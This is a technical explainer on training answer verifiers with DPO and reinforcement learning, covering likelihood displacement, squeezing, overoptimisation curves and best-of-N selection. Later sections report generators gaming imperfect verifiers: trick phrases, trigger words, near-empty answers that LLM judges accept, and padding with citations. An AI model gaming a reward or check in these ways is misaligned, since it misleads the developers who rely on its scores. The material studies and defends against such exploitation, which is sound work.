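The evidence is more encouraging for generators. *Reinforcement Learning*, a collection of paper summaries from the DAIR.AI Academy, describes a comparison in which online and partly online versions of DPO and GRPO clearly beat offline ones at mathematics and following instructions.

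Venkatkrishna and colleagues found less benefit from a partly online method for verifiers, GRPO with four updates per batch of samples. At 14 billion parameters, it scored 75.3%, only 1.4 points more than DPO, and used over four times as much compute. At 1.5 billion, it scored 39.0% and used less compute than DPO. They suggest that the earlier study got better results because its model didn't reason at length and its version of GRPO was older. They didn't test iterated DPO.

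### Which recipe developers use now

Online RL has become the usual last stage of training for strong verifiers with checkable labels. Chen and colleagues describe a progression from SFT to DPO to RL, and the newer work fits it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter verifier of mathematical proofs. *J4R*, by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, changed GRPO to make judges less sensitive to response order. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite reports on Kimi k1.5, Seed1.5-Thinking and an NVIDIA model as examples of companies using RL-trained verifiers in their own training. They note that adoption has been slower for code, where cost is an obstacle and many verifiers still output only a number.

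*AdvancedMathBench* also gives less reward to correct verdicts with poor rationales, since these may be lucky guesses. During training, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, compares each rationale with the reference judgement. A correct verdict gets 1, 0.75 or 0.5 depending on how well its rationale matches, and a wrong verdict gets 0. This reintroduces a learned judge, whose mistakes the verifier could learn to exploit. Comparing verdicts only with the answer key avoids that risk.

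Developers still choose DPO when they have little data or computing power, or when the difference they care about is hard to score. Both conditions applied to Gandhi and colleagues' small critics, which had only a few thousand training examples and used preference pairs chosen by a stronger model.

DPO is also still used to train solvers. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares it with SFT for models that write formal, machine-checkable reasoning, so the positive and negative samples are solutions. The two 4-billion-parameter versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO version solved 25 others and the SFT version solved 8 others. DPO mainly helped the model solve the same problems more reliably across attempts.

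## How preference optimisation can damage the verifier

DPO can make a verifier worse before anyone optimises against it. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while the verifier becomes less likely to write the correct verdicts it trained on.

In the earlier example, the chosen rationale gained 2 nats and the rejected one lost 3, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gave a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. If the chosen rationale instead loses 5 nats and the rejected one loses 10, the margin and the loss are the same, but the verifier is now about 148 ($e^5$) times less likely to write the chosen rationale.

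Training can reach this point without teaching the model anything about correctness. Suppose the chosen rationale has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the log-probability of every token in both falls by 0.05 nats, which makes each token about 5% less probable. The total log-probability then falls by 5 nats for the chosen rationale and 10 nats for the rejected one.

A fall isn't always harmful. A verifier can reject Tim's 42-dollar solution in countless ways, and its verdicts don't change if probability moves from one sound "No" rationale to another. Correct texts may also have little room to gain. If the reference model is right on an input with probability $a$, then averaging over its own correct samples gives

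$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\ \text{correct})}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \le \log\frac{1}{a}$$

For a verifier that is right 90% of the time, the limit is only 0.105 nats, so a small average drop is not a concern. The drop is harmful when the lost probability goes to wrong verdicts, bad rationales or unreadable text.

### Where the lost probability goes

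Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen text's probability likelihood displacement. To study it in the simplest setting, they had models answer whether they agreed with a statement, using a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on just one prompt at a time. The table shows averages over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, start and lowest point | Tokens that gained |
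|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85, 0.01 | mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65, 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98, 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99, 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it output "Yes". A language model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable when the model's hidden representation moves in the direction of its vector. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number measuring agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the representation moves towards agreement. This makes "Yes" more probable and "No"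 less probable, and the effect can outweigh DPO's direct increase in the probability of "No".

The last row of the table is closest to a verifier's task. The answer kept its meaning, but the probability moved to other spellings, such as "yes" in lower case. A score based on the probability of the exact token "Yes" would collapse. Adding the probabilities of all the spellings avoids this. DPO on a two-way label is nearly the same as SFT only when the model has two possible outputs, but a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary.

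Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The training instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both texts in the pair were refusals, like "No" and "Never".

When pairs are built from outcome labels, their two verdicts always differ, which gives the verifier some protection against DPO shifting probability towards the wrong verdict. Pairs that rank two correct verdicts by the quality of their rationales lack this protection. If both rationales end in "No", DPO could conceivably shift probability towards "Yes".

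### Why unlikely rejected texts make it worse

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. When a training step of size $\eta$ pushes down token $j$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta(1-p_j), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i$$

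The most probable of the other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. Here is one step with $\eta = 1$ on four possible tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. In contrast, pushing down A, which was already likely, raises the probability of all the other tokens. DPO makes its rejected texts less and less likely, so the squeezing effect should get stronger as training continues.

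DPO pushes the probability of the chosen text up as well as pushing the probability of the rejected text down. The upward push cancels the effect of the downward push wherever the two texts share the same context. After the texts diverge, only the downward push acts directly on the contexts in the rejected text, and its effects spread to other contexts through shared weights.

Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 chat pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected texts. Nearly all became less likely during DPO. Only the model's own top choice of token at each position became more likely, with the total log-probability of these tokens rising from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This can make a model repeat phrases and can strengthen its existing biases, so a verifier that already favoured "Yes" might favour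 it more.

The decline was also steeper after longer SFT. Long SFT on positive verdicts can therefore carry a cost that appears only when DPO begins.

More recent papers also link squeezing to the downward push on the rejected text. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in vision-language models when the model already separates the rejected text well from the chosen text. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) softens the downward push.

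### Rationales that are almost the same

Suppose two 200-token rationales for Tim's 42-dollar solution are identical until the last token, which is "No" in one and "Yes" in the other. The first 199 tokens cancel exactly in the DPO gradient, so the pair trains only the verdict, as in the one-token experiments. The main risk is then that probability moves to other spellings or to unreadable answers. The same reasoning can't support both verdicts, so the pair can also train the verifier to contradict its own reasoning. If the shared rationale accepts 8 dollars as the price of the bundle, DPO trains the verifier to reject the solution anyway.

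DPO is riskier for the text as a whole when the rationales diverge earlier. Suppose the correct rationale gives the bundle's price as 16 dollars and the incorrect one gives it as 8, and both then continue with the same words about adding Netflix. DPO raises the probability of those words after "16" and lowers it after "8". Because the model's hidden representations in the two places are similar, the downward push can also reduce the words' probability in the correct rationale.

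Razin and colleagues measure this risk with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the sums of the hidden representations over all positions in the chosen and rejected texts, then

$$\text{CHES} = s^{+}\cdot s^{-} - \|s^{+}\|^{2}$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen text's probability. When models were trained on groups of 512 chat pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen texts became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, didn't predict the falls.

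This conflicts with the earlier advice to use rejected texts that nearly match the chosen ones. Near matches isolate the mistake, but they also make the two texts' hidden representations more similar. The CHES score can't fully resolve this trade-off because it doesn't account for a shared opening cancelling exactly.

### Quality rises, then falls

Even when DPO works at first, too much of it can undo the gain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

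As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with the loosest limits on KL divergence peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The win rates fit a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found for models optimised against a separate reward model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted constants $a$ and $b$,

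$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

This peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preference pairs cover a tiny share of possible texts and leave the probabilities of the rest almost unconstrained. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers and one training pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first.

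They also trained a small network on eight inputs with eight possible outputs each. DPO raised the probability of one output from 0.11 to 0.23, even though no preference pair included it. For a verifier, such an output might be a rationale that never reaches a verdict. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the unreadable outputs of their smallest DPO verifier to limited capacity, but those outputs are also consistent with DPO raising the probability of text outside the preference pairs.

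The most extreme failure in the study by Xu and colleagues involved outcome labels. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs for coding competitions. After SFT, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could submit ten of 1,000 samples. After one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments. With PPO, it solved 22.4%.

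Test suites labelled the programs, so noisy labels probably weren't the main cause. The rejected programs came from the dataset rather than the model, so they were more likely to be programs the model would rarely generate, and the squeezing effect is strongest for those.

Verifiers that output only a label seem much safer. In Feng and Yang's experiment with two labels, DPO after SFT performed best in the fifth of six epochs or the ninth of ten, depending on how long SFT lasted. Their model had no third answer that could gain probability.

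### Length as a shortcut

DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a rationale's length can affect the loss as much as its reasoning. If the rejected rationales are longer, lowering every token's probability a little reduces the loss, as in the example with 100 and 200 tokens. This fits Razin and colleagues' results, where the rejected text was often longer in the pairs that caused the most displacement.

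Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a summary predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it best in the smallest model and in runs kept closest to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features.

DPO could bias the verifier towards longer or shorter rationales. If correct verdicts tend to follow long, careful checks, DPO may teach the verifier to write more without checking more. If wrong verdicts come from rambling rationales, it may teach the verifier to stop too early. A developer can look for this bias by comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected rationales, and can balance them before training.

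Another option is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its text:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\left(\frac{1}{|y^{+}|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

In the 100- and 200-token example, both averages are −0.05, so the margin is zero and the shortcut no longer helps. The coefficient $\beta$ must be much larger than usual because it now multiplies a per-token difference. Training can still make both texts less likely. Rafailov and colleagues instead penalised length during training and found that quality still rose and then fell.

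### Adding an SFT term

The most common repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen text to the DPO loss, as Wang, Xu and colleagues did for SFR-Judge. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{|y^{+}|}\right]$$

with $\alpha = 1$. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, to solve problems, so their positives and negatives were solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after one round:

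| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On both sets of maths problems, SFT followed by plain DPO did worse than SFT alone. This is evidence against the usual recipe, at least when the samples are solutions. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, especially after SFT. With the added loss term, that probability rose, and starting from an SFT model made no difference to GSM8K accuracy.

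The SFT term acts mostly late in training. DPO's gradient on the chosen text's log-probability is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, so it shrinks as the margin grows. The SFT term's gradient is proportional to $\alpha/|y^{+}|$, which stays constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$ and 200 tokens, these start at 0.05 for DPO and 0.005 for SFT. They become equal when the margin reaches 2.9, after the log-probability gap between the texts has grown by about 29 nats, and the SFT gradient is larger from then on.

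Removing the term made Huang and colleagues' judges less accurate, but adding it doesn't always help. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding it made maths agents worse over repeated rounds of DPO, and it helped only when the SFT model was substantially underfitted. The term did keep the chosen texts more likely. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. A higher probability for the chosen text is therefore a poor measure of success on its own.

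Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, offer a theoretical reason to include it. Many reward functions fit the same pairs but disagree about unseen texts. A cautious developer would choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these rewards:

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_{\text{pairs}}(r)\Big\}$$

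Here $y$ comes from the model being trained and $y'$ from a baseline, such as the chosen texts. $L_{\text{pairs}}$ measures how badly a reward fits the pairs, and $\eta$ sets the amount of caution. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The problem then reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the SFT loss on the baseline texts. In the example with three answers, the SFT loss favours the known good answer over the unseen one.

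They also prove that the resulting model's shortfall against a good target model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward lies between 0 and $R$ and belongs to the class of rewards considered, and that the pairs cover the kinds of text the target model writes. The swap also requires a condition that holds for linear rewards but may fail for neural networks.

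Outcome labels fit these assumptions poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels that agree 99.995% of the time imply a reward gap of 10, and the bound contains the factor $(1 + e^{R})^2$, which is about 485 million at $R = 10$. The argument still explains why imitating known good texts should discourage strange ones, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a verifier trained on an answer key.

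### Other repairs

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), penalises the model only if the chosen text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\ell^{+}$ and $\ell^{-}$ as the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\ell^{+} - \ell^{-} - \lambda\max(0, -\ell^{+})\big)\Big)$$

If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts have fallen by 5 and 10 nats, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$ give a margin of 0.1 × (5 − 25) = −2, compared with 0.5 without the penalty. The loss rises from 0.474 to 2.13, so lowering both probabilities in this way no longer gives a low loss. The penalty disappears once the chosen text returns to its original probability, whereas an SFT term keeps raising that probability.

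A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model, which reduced over-optimisation in the summarisation experiments. But Liu and colleagues note that $\beta$ changes only the strength of each pair's gradient, while an SFT term also changes its direction. A very large $\beta$ also has a drawback, because the summarisation models kept closest to the reference relied more on length.

Developers can also stop training early, but they need a measure that tracks the verifier's accuracy. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward was a good predictor of summary quality. Pang and colleagues instead chose the number of training steps by accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. Developers of a verifier can similarly sample verdicts on held-out solutions at each checkpoint and compare them with the answer key. Measuring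 accuracy separately on right and wrong solutions would reveal a drift towards "Yes", and counting unreadable outputs would reveal a collapse in format. With 1,000 solutions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so tiny differences between checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better.

With fresh pairs, the rejected texts are still ones the model is likely to write, which should weaken the squeezing effect. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, a second round with new samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%. Accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds. Xu and colleagues also sampled new programs for the coding task on which plain DPO had scored zero. The model then solved 3.2% of the problems, still far below the 15.2% solved with SFT alone.

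In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, adding an SFT term and filtering the pairs both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but keeping more made refusals drop again. A developer with few labelled problems may not be able to discard that much data.

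Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected texts before DPO. This makes the rejected texts more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting chat model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen texts. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For a verifier, this method would mean first training it to write the wrong verdicts that rejection sampling filters out. There is less reason to do this when the wrong verdicts are recent samples from the verifier, since it is already fairly likely to write them.

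## What happens when answers are optimised against an imperfect verifier

A verifier can fail in use even if DPO training did not damage it. Best-of-N and RL both favour high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the verifier has scored it wrongly.

### Why searching finds the mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of a generator's answers are correct, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. About 68% of the accepted answers are then correct. On harder problems, where only 1% of the answers are correct, the same verifier accepts about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones out of 1,000, so about 16% of the accepted answers are correct.

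With $a$ as the share of correct answers, $T$ as the acceptance rate for correct answers and $F$ as the rate for wrong ones,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{T}{F}$$

When this verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of 19. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct on the harder problems, the verifier would have to accept only about one in every 2,000 wrong answers.

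Drawing more samples doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. A developer who samples until the verifier accepts an answer needs about 7 samples on the easier problems and 17 on the harder ones, but the accepted answer still has a 68% or 16% chance of being correct, respectively. Over a mixed set of problems, extra sampling makes accepted answers less reliable. If half the problems are of each kind, 53% of accepted answers are correct when the generator gets one attempt at each problem. With unlimited attempts, this falls to 42%, because half of the accepted answers are then to harder problems.

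Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect verifier limits the accuracy gained from repeated sampling in code generation. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden test suite. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

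They also penalised wrong programs. In many settings, the best number of attempts was then below 10, and for weak models it could be zero. Given the odds above, if an accepted answer has a 68% chance of being correct, accepting it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.1 times the value of a correct one. At 16%, the limit is about 0.19 times.

Many verifiers are much worse than the one in the example. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in RL, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on competition mathematics. Acceptance by this verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 2.5, so if 10% of answers were correct to begin with, about 22% of the accepted answers would be correct.

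Choosing the highest-scoring answer has a similar problem. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top answer of 100 then scores about 3.5 above average, but half of that is error, because an answer is more likely to come first if the verifier overrates it.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then judge its own programs. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share passing the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

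### How true quality rises and then falls

In the model with normal errors, more search always improves true quality, though by less than it raises the scores. With a real verifier, more search can reduce true quality. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell beyond 400 solutions, which they attributed to rare wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also tried taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions, which makes one overrated solution less likely to determine the final answer.

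Gao and colleagues carried out the founding study of this decline. Measuring true quality with human raters would have been expensive, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

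They measured the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-N this has a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing among 16 answers uses 1.8 nats, 400 uses 5.0, and 60,000 uses 10.0. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold reward for best-of-N followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

For RL, the true reward followed $d\,(a - b\log d)$, with its own constants. Rafailov and colleagues later found the same form of curve in DPO training. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Best-of-N therefore over-optimises slowly. If the peak came at 400 samples, losing the whole gain would take over a billion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up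 to 60,000.

With larger proxies, the gold reward rose higher and declined less. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved results, but four passes over the same data did not. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Their setup may understate the problem because it treats the gold model as a perfect stand-in for people, whereas real labels contain mistakes.

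Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Spending $K$ nats is roughly like picking the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of $n$ normally distributed answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, where $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality. But $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. If a share $p$ of those answers is relevant to a given problem, the gain is at most

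$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Ten times as much data therefore supports about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-N. The extra gain is small because going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 12%.

The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples. The best gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Every estimate used a gold model and comparisons of general chat responses, so the constants won't carry over to a verifier trained on an answer key.

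### What reinforcement learning adds

The verifier from the first example can also show how RL exploits a verifier's errors. Suppose the generator is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts each correct answer with 95% probability. Suppose also that the verifier accepts a wrong answer only if it contains a trick, such as a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The trick then appears in 4.5% of the generator's answers.

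The formula for the best compromise between reward and KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its chance of acceptance. This gives:

| $\beta$ | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Acceptance rises all the way down the table, while accuracy peaks and then falls sharply. The trick is accepted slightly more reliably than a correct answer, and a small $\beta$ magnifies that difference. If the verifier always accepted the same 95% of correct answers, those answers would get the same reward as the trick, and accuracy would level off at 68%, the same ceiling as in sampling.

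A KL limit works well here if the developer picks the right $\beta$, but the developer can't tell from the acceptance rate where accuracy peaks. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The penalty didn't raise the gold reward achievable at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. With either method, the developer needs some true labels to decide when to stop.

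Real training differs from the formula because all problems share one set of parameters. A correct answer is specific to its problem, but the same trick may fool the verifier on thousands of problems, and each success makes the model more likely to use it on every problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this and found that exploitation grew with the number of prompts on which the same error worked. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

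A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training, partly because the generator can't learn to cause random errors. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random errors mainly weaken the training signal, multiplying it by $T - F$, where $T$ and $F$ are the fractions of correct and incorrect answers that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes this factor 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, a different model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

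Errors that the generator can trigger are far worse. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it.

Mixing in ground-truth checks helps, but it takes a lot of them. In the same experiments, when a trusted checker was used on every tenth training step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the trusted checker on every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead audits some of the answers against true labels and uses the results to correct the direction of training. In its language-model experiment, this correction reversed a trend in which reward rose while correctness fell.

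It also makes sense to look for exploitable errors before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes verifiers that err towards accepting answers, one of which led the generator to pad its answers with unnecessary citations. The researchers had predicted this by testing the verifier on constructed examples whose citations they controlled.

Another defence is to retrain the verifier during optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each round. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the gold reward is higher than with a single round by $b\,d\log k$. At the distance where the gold reward peaks with one round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, not an experimental result, and it must fail for large enough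 $k$. But fresh labels are easy to obtain when an answer key exists, so the approach is attractive for outcome-trained verifiers.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Some of the worst verifier failures don't require a sophisticated attack. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one by accident when an RL run collapsed. Their generator had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that typically open a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it was given the reference answer.

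They then gave many judges ten near-empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. Averaged across the responses and question sets, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are old, and newer ones may have learned to reject these particular responses.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by adding 20,000 examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. Each added example was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled incorrect. After SFT on the combined data, their 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses, and its agreement with human judgements stayed high. None of the test phrases appeared in the added data, so the verifier had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

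They didn't test this verifier in RL, where a generator can look for new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a related study that searched for short strings that a judge accepts, retrained the judge to reject them, and then used it as the reward. Over ten runs, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse they had caused. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time. Retraining on known exploits therefore makes new ones harder to find but doesn't remove them all.

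Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran the experiment closest to the supervised fine-tuning half of the recipe. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to compare answers with a reference, using rationales selected by rejection sampling, and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. After fine-tuning, 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

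The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original model but worse as an RL reward. The generator learned to exploit it, and the reward kept rising while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. Even at its best checkpoint, the generator averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when trained with the original model as verifier. Training with the rule-based checker alone gave 55.0%.

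Both model-based rewards included the rule-based checker, which uses ground truth, but this couldn't prevent the exploitation. The model checked only the answers that the rules hadn't accepted, and an answer earned the reward if either check accepted it. This corrected the rules' mistaken rejections but not the model's mistaken acceptances. To protect against exploitation, the ground-truth check would have to be able to overrule the model's acceptances.

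### Convincing wrong answers and groups of judges

Near-empty answers are easy for a person to spot, but Zhou's main experiment produced wrong answers that looked sound. Qwen3-4B solved GSM8K problems, judged its own solutions without a reference answer, and then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. Over two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

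Accuracy was that low because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning, which left many wrong answers that the verifier could mistakenly accept. With normal reasoning, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest on problems that the generator usually fails.

When Zhou used exact answer matching to choose the DPO pairs, the judge's acceptance rate hardly drifted from the true accuracy. This suggests that the judge's errors, not DPO, cause the drift. The drift also varied between runs, appearing in three of five with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge.

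Requiring several judges to agree offers limited protection because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each accepted 5% of wrong answers independently, all three would accept only about one in 8,000. But after the answering model was trained against the single judge, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

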